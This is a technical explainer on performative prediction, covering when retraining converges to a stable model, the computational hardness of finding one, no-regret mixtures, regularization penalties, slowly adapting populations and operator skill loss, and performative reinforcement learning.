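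Each step uses data from the current model, but the stable model is the best fit to the data it produces itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, following Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao, explain why the steps still lead to the stable model. When ρ is below 1, the gradient on the current data points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient on the stable model's data. The angle can reach about 64 degrees when ρ is 0.9 and 82 degrees when ρ is 0.99, so progress becomes less direct as people react more strongly to the model.

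Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence for small gradient steps only when ε was below γ/(β + γ), a stricter limit than the one for full retraining, and they left open whether the stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that γ/β is the exact threshold for gradient steps too. At or above it, on some problems gradient descent fails for every choice of positive step sizes, so taking smaller steps doesn't extend the guarantee to stronger reactions.

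### How much data each round needs

The results above assume unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite logs, but it requires ρ below 1/2. Under that condition, with high probability, the model will come within a chosen distance δ of the stable model and stay there.

The number of records needed each round grows in proportion to 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where m is how many numbers each record contains. If εδ is 0.1, then ignoring constants, each round needs about 1,000 records when a record contains three numbers and 10 billion when it contains ten. So many are needed because the proof requires the log to resemble the full distribution in every respect, even those that hardly affect the fit. The number also grows as people react less, because the proof requires the sampling error to be as small as the shift in behavior.

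Later methods need far less data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyze greedy deploy, which takes one gradient step after each new record and immediately deploys the updated model. If ρ is below 1 and the gradients are not too noisy, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of records. Again ignoring constants, reaching a typical distance of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 records, but also as many deployments.

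The alternative, lazy deploy, collects a batch of records before each deployment. If the batch for the kth deployment contains k² records, about 100 deployments could reach the same distance, using several hundred thousand records in total. Lazy deploy suits a control room better, because operators could hardly learn to use a tool that changed after every alarm. In simulations, it also did better than greedy deploy when the reaction was strong.

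Farina and Perdomo give the first efficient guarantee for full retraining from finite data. Their method fits each version of the model to the entire history of data, and the guarantee applies to a version chosen at random, not to the latest one.

All these guarantees assume that each record is an independent draw from D(θ). That may be reasonable for a bank with thousands of applicants, but a control room might have 20 operators who each produce 1,000 records a year, and records from the same operator tend to be alike. If 5% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between operators, then by the standard formula for clustered samples, the 20,000 records give about as much information about average operator behavior as 390 independent ones. More records from the same 20 people could not raise that figure above 400. The log may still describe these 20 operators well, but if a few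 of them retired, the data could change as much as it does under a new model.

Each version also inherits sampling error from earlier ones, and this error builds up more when the feedback ratio is higher. In the example with an outcome of 1 + εθ, suppose each fit adds an independent random error of the same typical size. The deployed model then keeps fluctuating around the stable one by about 1.2 times that size at a ratio of 0.5, 2.3 times at 0.9 and 7.1 times at 0.99. A small team that reacts strongly to the tool would therefore see its model keep changing even after retraining had converged as far as it could.

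### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them defaults. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features in their records: their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with a penalty that made the loss strongly convex.

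The simulated applicants wanted a lower predicted risk of default, but changing their features had a cost that rose with the square of the change. Their best response was:

new features = original features − ε × (the model's weights on those features)

If the model gave open credit lines a weight of 0.5 and ε was 1, every applicant would lower that feature by 0.5 on its standardized scale. These changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted, so they only disguised the risk.

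The main experiment set ε to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only 0.01 met the theorem's condition. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient steps showed the same pattern more slowly. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining converged close to the performative optimum at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100.

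The guarantee was very cautious in this setting. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reused the simulator with ten features and put the threshold for ε at roughly 0.01. They ran it at ε = 100, about 10,000 times the threshold, and found the stable model by retraining until it converged. The theorem must hold for the least favorable reaction of a given strength, and the simulated applicants' reaction was much more favorable.

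The simulation provides no evidence about how strongly real people react. The credit records were real, but the researchers calculated the applicants' reactions from the formula and chose ε themselves. In WhyNot, the software package that includes the simulator, ε is a setting with a default of 0.1. The experiment also treated the dataset as the whole population, which removed sampling error. Each round's reaction started from the original records, so changes that simulated applicants made in response to one model did not carry over to the next.

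## What happens when people react strongly to the model?

The contraction theorem stops guaranteeing convergence once the feedback ratio ρ reaches 1. Engineers can then search for a stable model by a method other than retraining, deploy a random mixture of models, or change the loss so that retraining converges again. Papers from 2026 establish the limits of each option.

### Searching for a stable model

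When a model has only one adjustable number, a stable model can be easy to find even though retraining fails. Suppose the outcome is the self-defeating 1 − 1.5θ with squared error, where retraining swings ever further from the stable model at 0.4. Deploying 0 produces a log whose best fit is 1, which is above the deployed value, while deploying 1 gives a best fit of −0.5, which is below it. The reaction has no jumps, so a stable model must lie between 0 and 1. Deploying 0.5 gives a best fit of 0.25, so the stable model is below 0.5. Deploying the midpoint each time halves the remaining interval, which is less than 0.01 wide after nine deployments in total.

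The engineers could not then go back to routine retraining, because an error of 0.01 would grow by half each round and reach about 0.58 after ten rounds. A model can be stable even if retraining does not correct small departures from it.

Halving works because a single number can only be too high or too low. No such shortcut exists in general for models with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete at feedback ratios just above 1.

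PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The standard picture is a huge, finite network of points joined by arrows, where each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The search starts at a point with an arrow out but none in. The path from there can't loop or continue forever, so it must end, and the task is to find an end. Following the arrows would eventually work, but the path may be too long for any computer to finish.

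A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and a computer can efficiently convert every other problem in the class into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method for finding stable models would also find Nash equilibria fast. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Finding a stable model is hard even in a simple setting where the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data, the data shift linearly with the model, and each parameter must stay between 0 and 1. Without the limits on the parameters, the stable model would be the solution to a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. With the limits, each parameter of a stable model may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations for a model with 20 parameters. Once the right combination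 is known, only linear equations remain to be solved, but the theorem implies that no method finds that combination efficiently in every case unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

How strongly people must react for the problem to be hard depends on the precision required. Suppose engineers accept a model if the slope of the loss on its own data suggests that no permitted change would lower the loss by more than some tolerance. The proof establishes hardness for ratios up to about 1.68 when the tolerance is 0.01, and up to about 1.07 when it is 0.001. Efficient methods exist for a narrow band of ratios above 1, which shrinks as the tolerance does.

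The same paper proves another limit without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If engineers can learn about people's reactions only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns, then for some reactions the number of deployments they need grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Linear reactions don't cause this problem. With noise-free data, 21 deployments would fully reveal a linear reaction to a model with 20 parameters, and the remaining difficulty would be computational.

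Assuming PPAD is hard, these worst-case theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every reaction, but they don't show that any particular control room is a hard case. Its alarm tool might have only a few parameters that affect what operators do. In the credit-scoring simulator, retraining settled even with reactions about 10,000 times as strong as the convergence theorem allows. It is also still unknown whether finding stable models is hard in ordinary strategic classification. The paper's conversion from two-player games needs a decision-maker who also controls how difficult it is for people to change their behavior, for example through audits, and the paper suggests that the ordinary version is easier. Engineers whose retraining fails may therefore find a stable model by other means, but they have no general guarantee.

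### Settling for a mixture

A stable mixture is easier to achieve than a single stable model. A mixture is a random choice among several models. Engineers draw a model, deploy it, record how people respond to it, and repeat. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled records than the deployed models had.

The cutoff example, in which no single model is stable, shows the difference. Everyone's outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is squared error. The table compares several ways of choosing the prediction. Those that involve two models use each one half the time.

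| Models deployed | Average loss | Loss of the best fixed model on the same records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Retraining on the latest log produces the first row. Switching between 0.49 and 0.51, by contrast, is stable to within about 0.01. Moving the two models closer to 1/2 shrinks this gap, but no mixture eliminates it. Deploying 1/2 every time is performatively optimal but not stable, because every outcome is then 0 and predicting 0 would fit those outcomes perfectly.

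The gap in the table is closely related to regret, a standard measure for learners that make predictions in rounds:

Regret(T) = total loss of the deployed models over T rounds − total loss of the best single model on the same T records

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round approaches zero whatever records arrive, even if an opponent chooses each record after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that any such learner leads to a stable mixture, however people react. If engineers choose with equal probability among the T models that the learner deployed, the expected gap is at most Regret(T)/T. The argument takes three steps:

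1. Drawing evenly from the T models recreates the conditions of the T rounds on average, because each model again faces the data that it induces.
2. Each logged record came from the distribution induced by the model then running. A rival model's advantage on a single record may be larger or smaller than its true advantage in that round, but these errors average out to zero.
3. The regret guarantee limits every rival's average advantage on the logged records to Regret(T)/T, so it also limits the expected advantage on the mixture's data.

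This argument holds however people respond. The learner's guarantee covers an opponent who reacts to every move, so it also covers operators who all step in at the same cutoff.

Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. In the cutoff example, starting from 0, its average regret is 0.235 after 8 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. It also works on the self-defeating outcome 1 − 1.5θ, where the successive models are 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.391, approaching the stable model at 0.4.

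This is consistent with the hardness result, because a stable mixture is a weaker requirement than a single stable model. Similarly, Nash equilibria in games are hard to compute in general, but players who each use a no-regret learner reach a looser kind of equilibrium in which their choices may be correlated.

The number of deployments is a more practical obstacle. For squared error with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the general bound for full-history retraining needs about 760 rounds to guarantee an expected gap of 0.01. A control room that updated its tool monthly would need more than 60 years. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a procedure that needs far fewer rounds. After each deployment, engineers calculate the average slope of the loss on the new log. They use the slope to find the side of the deployed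 model on which the loss would rise, and discard that side of the remaining range. Once the range is small enough, they stop deploying and use the saved slopes to calculate how often the mixture should draw each model they tried.

Apart from other logarithmic factors, the number of deployments grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of 1/tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore roughly doubles the number of deployments, while the bound for full-history retraining grows more than a hundredfold. This saves deployments but not data, because each deployment still needs more records as the tolerance shrinks. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case, which for a model with 1,000 parameters still means something like thousands of deployments.

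If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex, engineers can replace the mixture this procedure finds with the average of its models, which is stable to the same tolerance. Averaging can fail when reactions are stronger. For example, the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.5, which has a gap of 0.25 in the table.

The results for mixtures do need a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover most neural networks. As a counterexample, the same paper uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the prediction θ gets further from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the prediction, every deployed model has a loss of 1. But for any mixture of predictions between 0 and 1, at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 would have an average loss of 0.75 or less, so the mixture's loss is always at least 0.25 higher than that of the best fixed prediction.

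Low regret can also be a misleading sign of quality, because regret compares the deployed models with rivals on records that the deployed models produced. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that this comparison becomes problematic when the predictor's choices affect what happens next, since the rival's choices would have led to different records. In the example of coins that follow the forecast closely (ε = 0.6), a learner that always predicts 50% has no regret on average, even though that model has the highest performative risk.

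### Working under a tool that keeps changing

The definition of a stable mixture assumes that people respond to the model drawn rather than to the mixture as a whole. Farina and Perdomo defend this assumption with the example of Wisconsin schools, where each student responds to the prediction made about them. If no single model would have done better on average across all students, the education department has no reason to retrain.

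Operators are in a different position because they see many predictions from every model in the mixture. If operators step in whenever the displayed probability of an overload exceeds 50%, a mixture that displays 49% or 51% with equal probability is right on average. But each forecast is wrong by 41 percentage points, because the true probability is 90% when the display shows 49% and 10% when it shows 51%. Operators would probably notice that nearly identical forecasts preceded very different results. If they stopped relying on the 50% cutoff, they would no longer produce the data that made the mixture stable.

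If the engineers redraw the model for every alarm, operators can't learn the strengths and weaknesses of any one version. Redrawing it every few months gives operators time to learn, but they carry habits from one version to the next.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on all earlier models. In the long run, still no fixed model would have beaten a no-regret learner's sequence of models on the data from that sequence. But this guarantee applies to the models in the order the engineers deployed them. The engineers could not assume that drawing the same models at random later would be stable, because the operators' habits would have developed differently.

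The comparison also leaves out what operators would have done with another tool. If they have stopped opening low-scoring alarms, the learner may have very low regret on a log that omits the faults it missed.

### Penalizing large predictions

Hardt keeps a single model and changes the loss. His penalty on squared predictions, which sped up convergence in the video example, also works when feedback is too strong for plain retraining. Write f for the model's predictions, αf* for the stable signal (the part of the average outcome that does not depend on the model) and b for the feedback multiplier. The average outcome is αf* + bf, and retraining with a penalty of δ gives:

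next f = (αf* + bf)/(1 + δ)

Let α = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that all figures for the video platform are minutes of viewing above or below the average. A video with f* = 1 would get one extra minute from its quality alone, and each extra minute the platform predicts makes the video prominent enough to get two more.

Without a penalty, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 times f*, and never settles. The only stable point is −f*. There, the platform predicts that people will watch the good video for one minute less than average and gives it little prominence, and people watch it for exactly that much less. The predictions are accurate, but they rank the videos in reverse order of quality.

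With δ = 3, the same calculation gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 times f*, approaching 0.5f*. The penalty quadruples the curvature of the loss, which reduces the feedback ratio from 2 to 0.5. Retraining now converges from any starting point, and the predictions it reaches rank the videos by quality.

Engineers can estimate the feedback before retraining converges. Starting from 0, the first retraining step raises the prediction by 0.25 and the second by 0.125. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.5, which equals b/(1 + δ), so b is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The stable signal is (1 + δ) times the latest prediction, minus b times the one before. For the first step, this gives 4 × 0.25 − 2 × 0 = 1. The unpenalized stable point is therefore 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which engineers can calculate without deploying it.

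The estimate is sensitive to errors because it divides one small change by another. If sampling error made the second prediction 0.385 instead of 0.375, the estimate of b would be 2.16. The estimate becomes more sensitive as retraining converges, since by the sixth round the versions differ by less than 0.01. Outside changes can cause larger errors. If the stable signal rose from 1 to 1.2 between the two steps, the predictions would be 0.25 and 0.425, and the engineers would estimate a multiplier of 2.8. An operations team could get a wrong estimate this way if it updated its tool at the start of a hot summer.

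### Whether the penalized model is the one wanted

The penalized model keeps the order of the predictions but not their size. At 0.5f*, the platform predicts an extra half minute for the good video, but people watch it for two extra minutes. The platform can't fix this by displaying or acting on the corrected figure of two minutes, because the video would then get even more prominence and people would watch it for five extra minutes.

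The correct order may be enough for an alarm tool that only sorts alarms, but not when operators act at a fixed probability threshold or compare the tool's figure with another instrument's reading. The penalized model is also poor by the theory's own measure. Leaving aside random variation in viewing, its squared error for the good video is 2.25. Predicting the average for every video would give an error of 1, and the reversed ranking at −f* would give an error of 0. In this example, −f* is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, because the loss measures only accuracy and doesn't count burying good videos as a harm.

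Predictions can even end up in the wrong order if feedback is stronger in some cases than in others, and Hardt's formulas allow the multiplier to vary in this way. Suppose a second video has slightly higher quality, with a signal of 1.2, but people find it through links elsewhere, so its multiplier is 0. With δ = 3, the first video's prediction settles at 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5 and the second's at 1.2/4 = 0.3, which puts them in the wrong order. A penalty above 11 would restore the right order by making all predictions so small that they hardly affect viewing. This problem seems likely to arise in a control room, where operators may follow a tool closely on some types of alarm and ignore it on others.

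If only the order of the predictions matters, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale them to a fixed overall size after each round. He proves that their direction then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive multiplier that is the same for all cases, as long as the starting predictions aren't exactly reversed. Strong feedback still slows convergence. If the multiplier is nine times the strength of the stable signal, predictions that start out unrelated to quality could take 44 rounds to come within about one degree of the right direction.

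Full-history retraining, which worked for self-defeating predictions, does badly on the video example. Without a penalty, the prediction for the good video goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, and keeps rising by 1 each round until it reaches the limit the engineers have set. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for full-history retraining and gradient descent assume such a limit. If the limit is 10, then 10 is a stable prediction, because people respond to it by watching for 21 extra minutes and 10 is the closest permitted prediction. The prediction for a video with a tenth of the quality reaches the same limit more slowly. Both predictions are then stable in the sense of the theorem, but the model no longer ranks the videos by quality.

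Penalties have the opposite weakness. For the self-defeating outcome 1 − 1.5θ, a penalty of δ = 1 makes retraining converge, but it settles on a prediction of 0.29 while the outcome is 0.57. Full-history retraining would have found the accurate prediction of 0.4. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that extra regularization (another name for such penalties) can eliminate meaningful equilibria. In the video example, the penalty replaced an equilibrium that few people would want. Engineers therefore need to know whether a reaction reinforces or defeats the predictions before they choose a remedy, and they can use Hardt's two-step estimate to find out if little else is changing.

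### Where an independent signal could come from

Model-independent information can also come from only some of the records. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, a share of the records comes from a source that no model influences, and only the remaining share counts toward the feedback ratio. If the ratio would otherwise be 2, retraining is guaranteed to converge when more than half of the records are independent. A control room could create independent records by hiding the tool's score for some alarms and asking operators to investigate them anyway. If there were only a few such records, engineers could give them extra weight.

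The predictions could converge and still be extreme. If 60% of the platform's records came from viewers unaffected by its predictions, the prediction for the good video would settle at five extra minutes. The unaffected viewers would watch it for one extra minute and the others for eleven. Fitting the model only to the unaffected viewers' records would recover the stable signal of one extra minute.

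Hardt's result also requires that every kind of case keep appearing in the log, though the model may change how often. If operators never open the lowest-scoring alarms and the engineers train only on checked alarms, the alarm log fails this condition, and no choice of penalty can recover the missing information.

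## What if people adapt slowly, or the model acts instead of predicting?

The standard convergence theorem does not account for the habits that operators carry from one tool to the next. Someone who has relied on an alarm tool for two years will probably check fewer alarms under its replacement than a newcomer would. The theorem also applies only to models that predict, but some infrastructure software acts, for example by rerouting power or holding a train at a signal. Theorists have extended the results to both situations, each under its own conditions.

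### Behavior that depends on the past

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map. It takes people's present behavior and the deployed model, and gives their next behavior:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here d is the distribution of records that people produce. When engineers deploy θₜ, behavior moves from dₜ₋₁ to dₜ, and retraining fits θₜ₊₁ to dₜ. People's response is stateful because it depends on their present habits and skills as well as on the current model. If present behavior made no difference, the transition map would reduce to D(θ).

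An equilibrium now consists of a model and a distribution of behavior. People keep producing that distribution for as long as the model is in use, and the model is the best fit to it. Refitting the model to the current log is therefore no longer a complete test of stability. The refit might return the same model while operators' habits are still changing, and refitting to next month's log would then return a different one.

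In an example from Brown and colleagues, the loss is squared error and everyone produces the same outcome, d, which changes as follows:

next outcome = 1 + εd + εθ

Retraining sets θ equal to the latest outcome, so each new outcome is 2ε times the last one, plus 1. Starting from θ = 1 with ε = 0.4, the outcomes are 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and the sequence approaches 5. With ε = 0.6, they are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. Each change is then 1.2 times the one before, so the model never converges.

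The memoryless theorem requires only that ε be below 1 here, because β and γ are equal. If the outcome were 1 + 0.6θ, with no dependence on past behavior, retraining would settle at 2.5. With memory, each rise in the outcome feeds into the next round through both the model and people's habits. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits the effect of present behavior as well as that of the model. In the example, ε must be below 1/2 to meet this condition, and the failure at 0.6 shows why the stricter condition is necessary.

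### Waiting for behavior to settle

An obvious remedy is delayed retraining, in which engineers keep each version in place until behavior stops changing and only then refit. It does not help at ε = 0.6. If they hold the model at θ, the outcome settles where d = 1 + εd + εθ, which gives:

settled outcome = (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε)

The slope of this settled response is ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5. If engineers start at θ = 1 and wait, the outcome settles at 4. If they refit to 4 and wait again, it settles at 8.5, and after they refit to 8.5, it settles at 15.25. Each change is 1.5 times the last, so the model moves away faster per retraining than it did without the delay.

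This also holds beyond the example. The feedback ratio for the settled response is ε/(1 − ε) times β/γ, which is below 1 exactly when ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Brown and colleagues' guarantee for delayed retraining is stricter, requiring the settled ratio to be below 1/2, because the proof allows for behavior that has not fully settled when the engineers refit.

Delay doesn't save time at ε = 0.4 either. One retraining after complete settling leaves two thirds of the gap to the stable model, while two rounds of ordinary retraining leave 64% of it. The general bounds follow the same pattern, since ordinary retraining needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ) to come within a distance δ of the stable pair, while delayed retraining needs a number proportional to log²(1/δ). Delay does save retraining effort, which matters if every new version needs a safety review.

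### Slow adaptation

Brown and colleagues also describe a population that adapts gradually. In each round a fixed share of behavior switches to the response that the current model would eventually produce, and the rest stays as it was. Suppose that share is a tenth and that the settled outcome under model θ is 1 + 0.5θ:

next outcome = 0.9d + 0.1(1 + 0.5θ)

With retraining every round, this becomes 0.1 + 0.95d. The stable model is 2, and each round closes only 5% of the remaining distance to it. Starting from 0, the next three models are 0.1, 0.195 and 0.285. Closing 99% of the distance takes 90 rounds, or seven and a half years of monthly updates. It would take seven rounds if people adapted immediately.

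Small updates are therefore poor evidence of convergence, as they are when the feedback ratio is close to 1. Here the remaining distance is 19 times the latest update. Engineers who stopped retraining once consecutive versions differed by less than 0.01 would stop after 46 rounds, with the model at 1.81. The operators would keep adapting, and the tool's predictions would slowly become less accurate even though nobody had changed it.

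Slow adaptation also looks like strong feedback. Hardt's two-step estimate, which compares successive changes in the model, would give a multiplier of 0.95 and a stable signal of 0.1, while the long-run values are 0.5 and 1. The estimate still gives the right stable model, since 0.1/(1 − 0.95) and 1/(1 − 0.5) both equal 2, but it greatly overstates how much of the outcome is due to the model. Engineers could check by leaving one version in place. If the data keep changing under that version, either people are still adapting or the environment is drifting, and engineers may not be able to tell which from the log alone.

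Brown and colleagues' convergence theorem does not cover this example, even though retraining converges. The theorem uses a single ε for sensitivity to present behavior and sensitivity to the model. Nine tenths of present behavior carries over, so ε must be at least 0.9, and the theorem's condition fails. The same line of proof gives a more precise test with a separate bound for each sensitivity. Let m be the most that next behavior can move per unit change in present behavior, and r the most it can move per unit change in the model. Retraining converges if m + rβ/γ is below 1, and here the sum is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

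Slow adaptation can even stabilize a retraining loop. The table shows the factor by which each retraining multiplies the distance to equilibrium when a tenth of behavior adapts per round. A negative factor means that the model overshoots the equilibrium.

| Settled outcome | Retraining every round | Retraining after behavior settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5θ | × 0.95 | × 0.5 |
| 1 − 1.5θ | × 0.75 | × −1.5 |
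| 1 + 1.5θ | × 1.05 | × 1.5 |

The middle row shows the self-defeating prediction, for which memoryless retraining produces ever wider swings. When people adapt slowly, retraining every round approaches the stable model at 0.4 smoothly, because the engineers correct the model before people have fully reacted to it. If the engineers waited for behavior to settle before retraining, the swings would return. In the bottom row, where people's reaction strongly reinforces the prediction, slow adaptation delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

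People may also adapt at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated a bank facing three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the credit records from the earlier simulation. One group reacted to the current model, the second to the previous version, and the third to the version before that. Their theorem for such delayed groups requires only the memoryless condition, ε below γ/β, because everyone eventually reacts to the same model in the same way. Over the first ten rounds, at a reaction strength of 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest. Retraining every third round reduced the difference only to 2.09%. Accuracy reached a high level long before the model stopped changing, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that a loop has settled.

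### If lost skill does not return

Brown and colleagues assume that ε is below 1 so that every model has one settled response, whatever came before it. Under this assumption, two groups with different habits who use the same model become more alike each round until the difference disappears. The assumption fails when people permanently lose a skill.

Suppose operators who use tool A can still catch 90% of faults unaided, using tool B lowers that to 50%, and the lost skill never returns. One control room has always used A, while another switched from A to B and back again. Both now use A, but operators in the first room catch 90% of faults unaided and those in the second catch 50%, and the gap does not shrink. The sensitivity to present behavior is therefore at least 1. Tool A has no single settled response, so its long-run loss is undefined until someone specifies which operators are using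 it. Retraining might still converge in both rooms, but possibly to different models.

Very slow recovery satisfies the assumption but is not much better in practice than no recovery. If operators regained 1% of the skill they were still missing each month, they would need almost six years to regain half of what they had lost.

A population can also stay reliant on an AI tool even when every individual could relearn the skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who choose between their own skill and an AI tool, and who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance. Experts start using the tool only if tool-assisted work is worth more than expert work. But once everyone relies on the tool, a worker who gives it up starts with almost no skill, and has to relearn fast enough to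 win over others before going back to the tool. In the paper's main case, workers return to independent work only if the value of tool-assisted work falls below 32% of the value of expert work. This threshold rises to 49% if people relearn twice as fast, but it doesn't depend on how fast skill erodes.

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on history. If the tool's value rose from 60% of expert work to 110% for long enough and then fell back to 60%, the workers would keep using it. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model and distinguishes it from slow adjustment. Below a critical level of capacity, removing the assistance does not start a recovery, and workers need something else, such as protected practice or retraining, to rebuild the skill.

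How people's skill changes over time depends on whether they choose how much to rely on the tool. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that skill has a single stable equilibrium if the level of delegation is fixed. If delegation increases whenever assisted work appears to go better, small initial differences can lead to different long-run outcomes. A control room that sets the amount of manual work by rule would be closer to the fixed case than one that leaves it to each operator. All three papers are theoretical, and none estimates how quickly real operators lose or regain skill.

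### Models that act

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out in their survey that stateful prediction already resembles a control problem. The current distribution is the state of the system, deploying a model is an action, and people's response determines the next state. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model itself chooses an action at every step, such as rerouting power or leaving the grid alone, and its rule for choosing is called a policy.

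A policy acts in an environment described by rewards, which score each action in each state, and transitions, which give the probability of each next state. The policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy. If operators learn to override a rerouting tool, for example, the command to reroute no longer leads to the same next state. If each override takes staff time, the reward changes too.

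Performative stability and optimality can also be defined for policies. A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy has a higher value. It is performatively optimal if no other policy has a higher value when each is evaluated in the environment it produces.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, action a earns 0.5 − εθ and action b earns 0.5 + εθ. When ε is 0.2, the optimal policy chooses a with probability 0.25 and earns 0.525 on average. But under that policy b earns 0.55 and a only 0.45, so retraining would make the policy always choose b. That new policy is stable, but it earns only 0.5, because b's higher reward depended on the policy sometimes choosing a.

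### What retraining a policy requires

Retraining can change a policy abruptly because, in a fixed environment, the best policy usually takes the highest-valued action every time. A tiny change in the environment can make a different action best and change the policy completely. Mandal and colleagues add curvature to the objective with a penalty, as Perdomo and colleagues did for linear losses. They describe a policy by its occupancy, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies from the total reward. The penalty favors policies that spread their visits more evenly across states and actions.

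They prove that retraining converges if:

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) h⁴

S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. The horizon, h, is 1/(1 − discount factor), roughly the number of future steps whose rewards carry much weight. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the penalty λ must exceed about 197,000, and the transitions account for 96% of that. If rewards range from 0 to 1, such a penalty far outweighs them, and the stable policy mostly evens out its visits. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would multiply the required penalty by 10,000.

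The experiments converged with much weaker penalties. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid on which a learner and a group of followers share control of one moving piece. The learner chooses a direction, and the followers can override it, which reduces the reward by 0.05. Entering an ordinary square reduces the reward by 0.01 or 0.02, and entering a hazardous one reduces it by 0.5. The followers plan with altered versions of the grid, so they sometimes disagree with the learner about which squares are dangerous.

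With λ at 1, retraining did not converge when the followers' choices were very sensitive to small differences in value (a setting of 200). At a setting of 10, it converged only if the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties made it converge faster. This simulation is the closest in this literature to a control room where operators can override the automation. However, its followers respond according to a formula and adjust fully each time the learner changes its policy.

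A larger penalty cannot always compensate for strong reactions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theorem to systems with very many states, provided that a limited number of features describes them. Its guarantee requires the sensitivity of the transitions to stay below a cap that no choice of λ relaxes, but it sets no cap on the sensitivity of the rewards, because a large enough λ can offset it. These methods all seek a stable policy, whereas *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal one.

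### Policies in a slowly changing environment

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, study models that act in environments that adapt slowly. The next environment depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment, and they measure the two sensitivities separately. With finite data, the penalty that guarantees convergence is proportional to the dependence on the past if engineters retrain every round, but to the dependence on the current policy if they wait longer between retrainings. If the sensitivities were 0.9 and 0.05, as in the slow-adaptation example, waiting would allow a penalty about 18 times weaker, ignoring constants. Slow environments are still harder for both methods because the required penalty also grows as 1/(1 − dependence on the past), which is a factor of 10 at 0.9.

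Delayed retraining normally discards the data from the waiting period. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed version that keeps this data and gives later rounds more weight. In their experiments, the learner retrained every three rounds and took about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from the first, second and third. They reused the grid with one follower, whose behavior moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new response in each round. Over 20 trials, the mixed method settled fastest at both speeds, although it retrained a third as often as the ordinary method. A control room could similarly train on all the records since the last update and give the recent ones more weight.

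The researchers measured the distance between each policy and the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which shows how quickly the learner settled, not how well the final policy performed. Their theory also assumes that a policy left in place leads to the same environment wherever the environment started, so, like Brown and colleagues' theory, it fails when skill loss is permanent.

Much physical infrastructure involves continuous quantities such as voltage or speed. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) studies controllers of such quantities whose policy changes how one state leads to the next. If disturbances die out on their own, a stable controller exists when people's sensitivity to the policy, summed over the whole period of control, is small enough. If disturbances grow, the condition also requires people's reactions to be weaker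 at earlier steps, because early effects have longer to build up. A deviation of 0.01 that grows by 20% per step reaches 0.38 after 20 steps, while one that shrinks by 20% per step falls to about 0.0001.

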